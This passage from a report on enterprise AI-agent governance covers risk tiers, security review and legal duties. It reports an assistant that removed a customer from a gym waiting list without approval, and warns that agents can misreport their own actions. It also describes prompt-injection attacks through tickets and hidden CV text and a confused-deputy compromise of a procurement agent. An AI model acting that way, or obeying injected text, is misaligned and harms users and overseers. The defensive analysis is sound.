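| Reach of permissions | 1 | 2 |
| Volume | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Both agents fall in the medium tier, and the meeting agent looks slightly riskier. The total is misleading because adding the scores lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. Limiting the agent to one payment a day doesn't make a large payment to a fraudster any easier to recover.

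A simple remedy is to set a floor that puts any agent that can take a hard-to-reverse action with serious consequences in the high tier, whatever its total score. Floors work better if the company reserves them for consequence and reversibility. If the company instead rated each agent by its highest single score, nearly every proposal would go to the committee, because almost every agent scores 3 on something. The meeting agent, for example, would be high-risk because it scores 3 on autonomy and volume.

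Volume needs different treatment because it multiplies consequence. One wrong $500 credit matters little to a bank, so the refund agent would score a 1 on a form that rates the consequence of a single action. The form should also record the possible loss per day.

### The refund agent at each autonomy level

The bank could deploy the refund agent at any of the four autonomy levels, and the tier and route would change with the level.

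| Autonomy level | What the agent can do | Tier | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Read the transactions and summarise the dispute | Low | The governance team checks the card; the head of card disputes approves |
| Recommend | Propose a credit or a refusal, which an employee decides on and enters | Medium | Security and compliance review; the head of card disputes approves |
| Act with approval | Post the credit once an employee approves | High | Security, legal, compliance and model risk management review, then a committee; the executive in charge of cards approves |
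| Act autonomously | Post or refuse credits without asking | High, and probably above the executive's loss limit | The same reviews; the chief executive must accept the remaining risk, or the owner must propose tighter limits |

The first row applies only if the bank has already cleared the agent's platform for customer data. Otherwise, even the assistant needs a privacy and security review. At the second level, the agent can't pay anyone, but employees may accept whatever it proposes. If a proper check takes four minutes, 2,000 disputes need about 133 hours of work, or 17 people on eight-hour shifts. If the proposal provides only three reviewers, they have 43 seconds per dispute. The governance team should ask for the staffing plan to see whether employees will really be making the decisions.

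The third level moves to the high tier because the agent now has permission to post credits. If the approval step fails, up to $1 million a day can go out. The bank shouldn't lower the tier because of that step before anyone has tested it, or the agent would skip the review meant to test the step. When setting the tier, the bank can take into account a limit that the governance team can confirm immediately, such as a $500 cap in the payment system.

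The bank will probably lose far less than $1 million. If the agent credited every dispute, 1% of the credits were wrong and the average credit was $80, the mistakes would cost $1,600 a day. But at intake nobody has measured the error rate, and errors may not be independent. If fraudsters find a form of words that gets any claim accepted, thousands of wrong credits could follow. Setting the tier by the most the agent could pay out is therefore safer, and the people who later test the agent can estimate the expected loss.

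BCG's approach suggests refusing proposals at the fourth level. Mills and colleagues say most organisations should prohibit, for example, an agent that runs on a newly adopted model, uses external data, and can change account settings or initiate transactions without human approval. The refund agent can initiate transactions without approval, but it needn't use a new model or external data. The owner could also narrow the proposal by capping each credit at $50 and total credits at $20,000 a day, and by sending every refusal to an employee. Spending limits alone don't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. With these limits, the bank could reasonably treat the agent as medium risk.

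### Tiers for individual actions

A company can also sort one agent's actions into tiers. Dayos, whose agent for IT requests appears in IMDA's case study, scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, which the agent handles alone, and a sample is audited every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the last 10% are off limits to the agent.

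This gives the agent freedom where mistakes do little harm, but the categories have to be clear. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, and a request for access to a payroll folder might seem to be both. Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) recommends a set of tiers with a similar problem. As State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) describes them, medium-risk actions take effect at once and are reviewed within 24 hours, while high-risk actions need approval first. An email to a customer fits both tiers, because customer communications are medium-risk and external communications are high-risk. If it is treated as medium-risk, the review happens after the email has been sent. Rules based on permissions, such as "any tool that sends a message outside the company needs approval",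 leave less to interpretation.

### Choosing the route

Risk isn't the only thing that determines how much review a proposal needs. Mills and colleagues would also consider novelty, meaning whether the company has seen a similar use before, and readiness, meaning whether it already has suitable safeguards. They describe four routes:

- Self-service, for common uses with low risk. The team follows standard practices and starts without waiting for approval, within hours.
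- "Trust but verify", for higher but familiar risks. Reviewers look only at what is new, which takes days. An example is a customer service chatbot that the company extends to another product line.
- Strategic review, for high or novel risks, such as an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans. Technical, business, legal and security experts assess it in depth.
- Prohibited, for uses that exceed the company's appetite for risk or break its rules.

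They suggest that self-service could cover at least 75% of requests, the second route up to 20%, and strategic review 5% to 15%. Of 400 proposals a year, 20 to 60 would then need strategic review, well within the 130 that a committee can handle. These shares are a consultancy's expectations rather than measurements, and a bank whose agents mostly touch customer accounts would surely have fewer low-risk proposals.

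MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts proposals more by what the agent can do. According to IMDA's case study, the company uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and access to data. Proposals at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need testing and a review by the company's systems architects. MSD will not enable higher levels of autonomy until it has software that enforces its policies while agents run.

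Companies have good reason to add reviewers when a proposal is new to them, but less reason to remove reviewers when it is familiar. A bank may know its refund process well, but an agent handling refunds could still pay out $1 million a day. A previous review can save work on the parts that haven't changed, but it shouldn't lower the proposal's risk tier.

### How teams get a lighter tier

A team can get a lighter tier by splitting one proposal into several. The refund agent could become one agent that recommends credits and writes them to a list, and another that posts the credits on the list. Each looks fairly safe because the first can't pay anyone and the second makes no judgements, but together they issue credits autonomously. The team could also propose 20 regional agents that handle 100 disputes a day each. Each agent would have a limit of $50,000 a day, but the bank's total exposure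 would still be $1 million a day.

Splitting an agent into several can be legitimate. In its advice on the OpenClaw platform, IMDA prefers several agents with narrow roles to a single all-powerful one, because each then needs less access. But if one agent's output can lead to another agent's action without a person deciding in between, the bank should put the whole chain in one tier. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted maps of which agents and tools connect to each other, and a governance team could use such a map to find these chains. The team should also add up the limits of agents that share an owner or a purpose.

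Teams can also understate an agent's autonomy. A team might describe the refund agent as acting with approval even though employees approve credits in batches of 200 with one click. The test in the agent card won't detect this, because the credit does wait for the click. The staffing plan or data from after launch may reveal the problem. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If employees approve nearly every credit within a few seconds, the bank should treat the agent as autonomous.

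Often nobody intends to deceive. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents that began by flagging anomalies for people to act on. The agents were reliable, so firms relaxed the confirmation requirements, then raised the autonomy thresholds and connected more systems. After 18 months, the agents had high-risk powers but were still governed as a cautious pilot. Each step was reasonable, but "No one made the decision at all." Saxena draws on conversations with banks and payment networks but names none of them.

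Saxena's employer, the Responsible AI Institute, developed the ARC classification method partly to prevent this. It covers twelve aspects of an agent and rates what the agent can do, regardless of its stated purpose or the supplier's claims. A material change to the agent's authority, tools or data access requires a new rating.

The self-service route is the easiest to abuse, since nobody reads a proposal before the agent starts. A governance team can deter abuse by checking a random sample of proposals each month against the agents' real settings. Speeding up committee review may work better, because a team that expects to wait six months for a decision has a strong reason to understate the risk in its proposal.

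### FinCo's review committees

One financial firm did have waits that long. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed 17 of its leaders in 2025 for *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR). The briefing calls the firm FinCo to protect its identity.

FinCo is a global financial services firm with largely independent business units. In late 2022, its employees began using generative AI tools without permission to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives were alarmed, and the company responded with principles for responsible AI and a comprehensive policy. The policy took nearly a year to complete, involved hundreds of people and was out of date by the time it was finished.

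FinCo also set up AI review committees and routed proposals to them by risk rating. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals every month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones every quarter. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each had their own criteria and did not coordinate. A low-risk agent prototype with no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

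FinCo employees needed sign-off from both the legal team and a review committee even to use FinGPT, an internal platform that blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information. Frustrated teams went back to unsanctioned tools, and suppliers pitched products directly to business leaders who couldn't get approval. Unauthorised use became more widespread than it had been before the company had any controls, and the board ordered a redesign.

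FinCo sorted its proposals by risk, but its mistake was that a low rating changed which committee saw a proposal and hardly reduced the work. Van der Meulen and colleagues say the committees could not keep up with the number of proposals, so queues formed. The monthly schedule alone cannot explain a six-month wait. If a committee can decide 10 proposals a month and receives 15, the backlog grows by five a month. After a year, 60 proposals are waiting, which is six months of work. Meeting more often would help, and so would sending the committee fewer proposals.

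Another highly regulated organisation in the briefing took the second approach. Only high-risk proposals went to a full committee. Teams could proceed with medium-risk proposals on self-service platforms that had controls already in place, and with low-risk ones using approved tools. Reviewers used a simple form to choose the route, without holding a meeting. The organisation also required a "look back" at earlier projects to check whether their risk had changed.

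van der Meulen and colleagues call this approach minimum viable governance, the least governance that manages risk effectively while letting the organisation pursue opportunities. They treat longer decision times and growing unauthorised use as signs of too much control, and more incidents or gaps in the audit trail as signs of too little. The FinCo case is persuasive on how a slow process can defeat itself. But it is one company, seen through interviews with its leaders, and the briefing doesn't say what harmful proposals the committees stopped or how the redesign turned out. It also has no comparison of incidents or approval times at the organisation with three tiers.

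The briefing reports that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices halved the average time they took to make complex decisions. This figure comes from van der Meulen's earlier research in *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale*, based on a 2022 survey of 342 organisational leaders, rather than from FinCo. The same research found that large companies with decentralised decisions took about 244 days to identify and act on opportunities, compared with 566 days for centralised ones. Both findings concern decision-making in general and don't measure how long companies take to approve AI agents.

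### Whether review slows deployment

Several surveys seem to contradict the FinCo story. Schellman surveyed 525 US professionals in April and May 2026 and found that 78% of organisations with mature AI governance had agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose governance was still developing. Computer Weekly's *Domino Data Lab* reports a survey from that company, which sells software for building and running AI. In that survey, 75% of organisations with fully integrated AI governance said they were delivering AI significantly faster, compared with 23% of those whose governance was falling behind.

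In contrast, Osterman Research's survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations had delayed deployments of both agents and generative AI, by almost six months on average, mainly because of concerns about data security and governance. This doesn't show that slow reviews caused the delays, and a delay can be worthwhile. In the same survey, 88.4% of organisations reported at least one security incident involving agents in the past year. AvePoint, which paid for the survey, sells governance software and benefits from these concerns.

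Schellman's result is a correlation, so governance may not be what gets agents into production. State of AI points out that companies with mature governance probably also have good engineering teams, working identity systems, bigger budgets and executive support, all of which make deployment easier. Companies could also be improving their governance because they already have agents running. In Domino's survey, financial firms led on both governance and speed, which would fit either explanation.

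The measures are weak too. Companies rated their own maturity, and in Schellman's survey 74% thought they could pass an AI audit while only 27% called their governance fully mature. Domino reports that fully governed organisations were 3.9 times as likely to have reached "governed agentic deployment", but that result is partly circular because governance is part of the outcome. Having agents in production also doesn't show that a company approves them quickly, since it could have dozens and still take six months to approve each one.

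State of AI accepts most of these objections but still concludes that nothing in the data supports the idea that governance holds agents back. That is true of Schellman's data, but it doesn't rule out delays from review, and FinCo's committees clearly caused them. The two findings are compatible if "mature governance" often means clear tiers and ready-made controls, and FinCo had committees but too little of either. Schellman's survey gives some support to this reading, since only 22% of organisations with agents in testing or production had defined thresholds for human review, while 32% reviewed every action an agent took.

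A company can get better evidence from its own records. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking incidents and the time to a decision, and these figures are more useful if the company separates them by risk tier. The company could also introduce a faster route for low-risk proposals in a few randomly chosen business units first, then compare their waiting times, incidents and unregistered agents with those of the other units.

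## What security reviewers check and can block

Security reviewers ask what an agent could do if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it. They first give the agent its own identity, because if it shared an employee's account, blocking the agent would also lock out the employee. They then list every system the agent can reach so they can limit its permissions to what the task needs. Finally, they examine its outside inputs and connected tools, and confirm that logs record its actions and that someone can cut off its access.

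The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NIST is still developing its position. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of questions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses. A series of blog posts followed, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. NIST also plans sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents, but in October 2026 the project page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered only an outline for predictive AI. For now, companies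 that approve agents therefore have to work from general advice and older identity standards.

### An identity of its own

Letting an agent log in as the employee who uses it is often the quickest way to get it working. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, compares this to giving another person your password. The logs record everything the agent does under the employee's name, so an investigator can't tell whether the employee or the agent made an unauthorised change. Members of the foundation's group report seeing this at private equity firms, where AI assistants had access to email and shared documents.

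NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A log can then show that a refund agent posted a credit on behalf of a particular employee. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that companies keep a registry of agents and have their systems deny access to any agent that isn't in it.

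Access systems built for people don't suit agents well. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that these systems are designed for long-lived human accounts, while an agent may exist briefly and act for many users at once. The coalition, an industry group, proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent.

Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft. Many agents use an API key, a fixed code that gives one program access to another and works for anyone who obtains it. NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token, a temporary credential, is much less useful to a thief if it expires after five minutes. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA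 finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

### Every system the agent can reach

An agent can reach more than the tools named in its proposal. It may get into systems through other agents, passwords stored in files it can read, or the access of the person who created it.

A healthcare governance professional whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed described how a shared agent can expose patients' health records to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. A colleague with access to the records builds an agent, which runs with its creator's access, and shares it with that employee. The employee can then get information from the records by asking the agent. This can happen without either of them intending a breach, and the records system receives only requests made with valid access. If an attacker later compromises the agent, everything its creator can open is exposed as well.

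The remedy is to let the agent retrieve only what both it and the person asking are allowed to see. The colleague's question would then return no patient records. As an example of overly broad access, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. The same rule would fix that. The rule is harder to apply when an agent combines sources, because the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts. Booth and colleagues list this as an open question. An agent that runs overnight without a user needs its own fixed permissions.

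Indirect access can be just as dangerous. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. A reviewer should therefore judge a connected tool by what the agent can do, even if the tool itself does little.

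### Permissions cut to the task

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that did not follow this principle. The agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company had no procedure for fitting credentials to an agent's narrow task, so the agents ran on service accounts (accounts meant for software) with far more permission than they needed. Access reviews then found permissions that no job role justified, because the company's roles assumed human employees with defined duties. Auditors count such excess permission as a control failure even if nobody has attacked the system. The paper covers a single deployment, but it was written by people who worked on that deployment and it reports problems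 with their own work.

The bank's refund agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the card disputes team already has a service account and the developers ask to use it.

| Tool | What the existing account allows | What the refund agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction search | Read any customer's transactions | Read those of the customer in the open dispute |
| Dispute file | Read, edit or delete any file | Read the open file and add notes |
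| Credit posting | Post up to $5,000 to any account | Post up to the disputed amount, and never over $500, to the card in dispute, once an employee's approval is on record |
| Customer email | Write to any address | Write to the customer's address on file |

At 2,000 credits a day, the existing account could pay out $10 million, ten times the figure the bank used to set the agent's risk tier. If security can't get the permissions reduced, it should send the proposal back for a new risk rating. The approval condition in the table is also a security control. When the payment system itself checks for approval, the agent can't post a credit without it, whatever the model outputs.

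Booth and colleagues ask how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving the agent little access at first and widening it in stages. It also recommends checking permission at each request, since a permission checked only at startup may outlast the reason for it. Companies can also limit the agent's results, which are easier to predict than its steps. For example, a bank may not know which records an agent will consult first, but it knows that no refund should exceed the disputed charge.

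These limits also help when there is no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved removing anyone, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. A booking system that enforced its own time limit and let customers change only their own entries would have prevented both actions.

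NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding forgotten credentials. Reviewers should therefore look for stored passwords and keys in the places the agent can read, and test whether its restrictions hold.

### Outside inputs and connected tools

An attacker who plants instructions in a support ticket, as in the earlier example, is using prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection may never be fully fixed and compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by marking the entry as data, so the database never treats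 it as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It processes its instructions and the outside text together to predict the next text. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve it. Developers can train models to favour their original instructions, label outside text as data or filter out suspicious content. David C accepts that these measures can make attacks harder but warns against any product marketed as stopping them.

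A defence with a high success rate can still fail against repeated attempts. If it blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers learn from failures, so their chances may be better. The model's good behaviour makes a successful attack less likely, but permission limits matter more because they restrict the damage an attack can do if it succeeds. For example, a payment system that rejects credits above $500 will do so however persuasive the attacker's text is.

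David C recommends assuming that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the agent has. If the company can't tolerate the result, the task may not suit a language model. David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading email from strangers would have no privileged tools.

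Taken literally, the rule would make the refund agent useless, because it has to read claims from customers, who can't credit their own cards. The bank could use one component to extract the date, amount and merchant from the claim and pass only those fields to the component that proposes a credit. Guda and colleagues used a similar extraction stage in their identity-checking system. They say it reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because a manipulated value could still pass through a permitted field. So the bank would still need the $500 cap and the employee's approval.

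Connected tools need the same scrutiny, because a tool's response also becomes part of the model's input. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Approving a specific version matters because a supplier can change what a tool does after the review. The directorate also notes that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so it recommends a standard, neutral format for those descriptions.

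### Logs and a way to cut off access

Even a complete log may be of little use for explaining an agent's decisions. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents' tool calls were recorded, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the decisions they had contributed to. A security reviewer can test for this by picking a refund from a trial run and asking the team to reconstruct which customer record the agent read, which tools it called, who approved the credit, and what permissions were active at the time.

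Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones often valued "decision traces", which include the model's written reasoning, more than ordinary logs. These traces help developers find faults, but they are weaker evidence of what happened because an agent can misreport its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and preventing agents from altering those logs. The bank should therefore rely first on the payment system's records.

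Finally, the reviewer confirms that someone can revoke the credentials of the agent and of any other agents it has started. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even after the company has withdrawn the agent's access. If the refund agent handles its 2,000 disputes over eight hours, it could issue another 250 credits with a token that has an hour left, or about 21 with one that has five minutes left. Systems that check authorisation at every request can avoid most of this delay. The conditions of approval cover who should revoke credentials after launch, and when.

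### What the chief information security officer can decide alone

The official guidance describes controls but leaves each company to decide who may impose them. The chief information security officer (CISO) can usually revoke an agent's access or refuse to issue it credentials without asking a committee. It makes sense for one person to make these decisions because they are either urgent, as when an attacker may control an agent, or apply a standard the company has already agreed on, such as a rule that every agent must be registered.

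Other decisions involve interests the CISO doesn't represent. A committee or senior executive should decide whether to grant an exception to a security standard, ban a whole class of agents, or keep a valuable agent switched off for months. The business executive who accepts the agent's other risks also accepts the residual risk of prompt injection, and security should tell that executive clearly what the agent could do in the worst case.

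The CISO's control over credentials can amount to a veto, even if company policy gives security only a right to be consulted. A committee may approve the refund agent, but the agent can't post a credit until someone gives it access to the payment system. If the team that runs the identity system reports to the head of IT, however, a CISO who objects may have to persuade a colleague to withhold the credentials.

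A veto by security reviewers can be hard to see, because a request may wait in a queue for months without anyone formally refusing it. The company can prevent this by setting a deadline for the reviewers' answer and requiring written reasons for a refusal.

### When the business goes round security

A CISO is likely to be blamed for a breach but get little credit for the money an agent saves, so blocking the agent is safer for them personally. A business manager gets credit for the savings and may expect security to deal with any breach. NIST observes that early agent projects put features and immediate value ahead of security, and calls this understandable given the pressure on executives to show a return on AI spending.

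Refusing an agent doesn't necessarily keep it out of the company, as FinCo's committees discovered. An unapproved agent may run on an employee's own account, which can make it more dangerous than the version the company refused, because security has no separate identity to revoke and no reliable record of what the agent did.

Agents that security teams can't see seem to be common. In Osterman Research's survey, a fifth of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The true share may be higher, because a company that can't see such agents may not know it has them. The survey didn't establish how many of these agents began as refused proposals, so it can't show how much of the problem results from security teams' refusals.

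Security teams sometimes have good reason to refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the refund agent once it can post credits. But they also recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect that some companies will use agents for riskier tasks. A CISO can fairly cite the advice as a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether a particular agent with tight limits is acceptable.

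NIST warns that people who receive too many access requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. If security reviewers let an agent run, they would therefore do better to require an employee's approval only for the few actions that matter most, rather than for every request, and enforce the other limits in software.

A refusal is most useful when it comes with an alternative. Security might reject the refund agent's request for the existing service account but offer read-only access within a day, and permission to post credits once the payment system can enforce the cap. NIST reports broad agreement that the secure option also has to be the easy one for consumers, and the same is surely true for employees with a deadline. Companies can encourage this approach by judging a CISO on how long decisions take and how many unregistered agents are found, as well as on breaches.

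## What legal, privacy and compliance reviewers check and can block

Legal, privacy and compliance reviewers check what the company may lawfully let an agent do. Before approval, counsel needs to know whether the agent can bind the company to a contract, who is liable for its errors, which decisions must be explained or reviewed by a person, what data it may use, and what the supplier contract and insurance cover. Several laws on these questions changed in 2026.

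### Legal advice and legal prohibitions

Most of what lawyers tell a business is advice about risk. Counsel might warn that customers could read the refund agent's emails as promises, and suggest safer wording. The executive who accepts the agent's residual risk can still launch it with the original wording, provided they understand the likely consequences.

Nobody in the company can waive a legal prohibition. Since February 2025, for example, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A German call centre therefore can't deploy an agent that scores how cheerful its staff sound.

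Many objections fall between a legal prohibition and a business choice, because the law often allows a use only on some condition. For example, a lender may use an agent to refuse credit if the lender can give applicants the real reasons. If counsel writes "high legal risk" on every kind of objection, the executive can't tell which ones they may override. Reviewers should state whether the law forbids the use, allows it on a condition, or leaves the choice to the business. An executive who suspects reviewers are being too cautious can ask which provision forbids the use. If the law is unsettled, the general counsel should decide whether the company's reading is reasonable, because the agent's sponsor has an interest in the answer.

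### Whether the agent can bind the company

In the US, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and it applies between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. In the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14* lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, accepts contracts formed by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

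The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably commit their users to purchases under these rules. The model law's official comments call an electronic agent a tool of whoever uses it. They also anticipate that programs might one day act autonomously, and they leave courts to adapt the definition. But Patel's *Contracting by Agent* notes that it is harder to say which terms govern and what counted as acceptance when assent is spread across settings, permissions and actions.

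Suppose a company instructs its purchasing agent to order no more than $10,000 of goods at a time, and the agent accepts a quote for $45,000. The supplier didn't know about the limit, so the company will probably have to pay or negotiate. Counsel should ask for an ordering system that rejects orders above the limit, and for a notice to regular suppliers that such orders need a manager's signature. Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* lets a court grant relief when agents' dealings result from fraud or electronic mistake. But the statute it belongs to covers software and other computer information, and few states have adopted it, so a buyer of ordinary goods shouldn't count on it.

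An agent that shops on other companies' websites may also need their permission. Patel reports in *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* that in March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, finding that a shopping agent may have violated federal law. The injunction is provisional and doesn't settle the question.

### Who is liable for the agent's errors

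In the best-known case, the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about reduced bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt asked about the fares after the death of a grandmother in November 2022, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's web page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

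In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the claim, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

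The decision has limited force as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and because Air Canada presented a weak defence. The airline relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the case leaves open whether well-drafted terms could limit liability. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Other courts can therefore reach the same result without new doctrine, which makes the ruling more useful as a guide.

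Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A bank whose refund agent misstates the deadline for disputing a charge could defend itself better if it had test results and could show how quickly it corrected the error. But care is often no defence to breach of contract, so a bank that promises a credit and then withholds it may be liable even if it tested the agent thoroughly. Small claims also add up. If an agent gave 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, damages at Moffatt's level would total C$650,880.

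### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the act. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a July guide for examiners, says a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them.

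According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that under Regulation B, a statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards is insufficient.

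These rules don't fit a bank's lending agent well. Regulation B classes any method that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include an agent that reads and assesses an application. The commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental refusal to be based on what "the person making the decision" reviewed, but no person makes the decision when an agent refuses an applicant. If an applicant passes the credit-scoring stage and the agent then refuses them, the reasons must come from the agent's part of the process.

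The agent can write a fluent refusal letter, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Compliance can test this by rerunning a large sample of refused applications with only the stated factor changed. If letters cite length of residence but a longer residence almost never changes the result, the bank should find out what is causing the refusals before it launches the agent. Judgmental systems also generally aren't allowed to consider age directly, so the bank should withhold dates of birth from the agent and use another component to check that applicants are old enough to borrow.

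The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars on explaining credit decisions that rely on algorithms (Federal Register, 2025). The circulars only interpreted the rules, so the duty to give reasons remains. In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statute requires, and noted that state attorneys general and other federal agencies keep their powers.

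In April 2026 the CFPB also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The change took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Fair Housing Act and state laws apply separately, so a bank still has good reason to compare an agent's refusal rates across groups.

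### Decisions without a person in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

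An autonomous lending agent clearly falls under this rule, and an agent that only recommends may fall under it too. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Counsel therefore can't assume an agent is exempt because the proposal lists its autonomy level as "recommend". If credit officers follow the agent nearly every time, a court could find that the agent makes the decisions. The bank needs officers with the time, information and authority to disagree, or it must meet the conditions for automated decisions.

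The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

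### The EU AI Act's duties for deployers

The AI Act puts further duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, when the system is high-risk. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, as are many uses in employment, so the lending agent would qualify but the refund agent probably would not. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the start of these duties was postponed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 by an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

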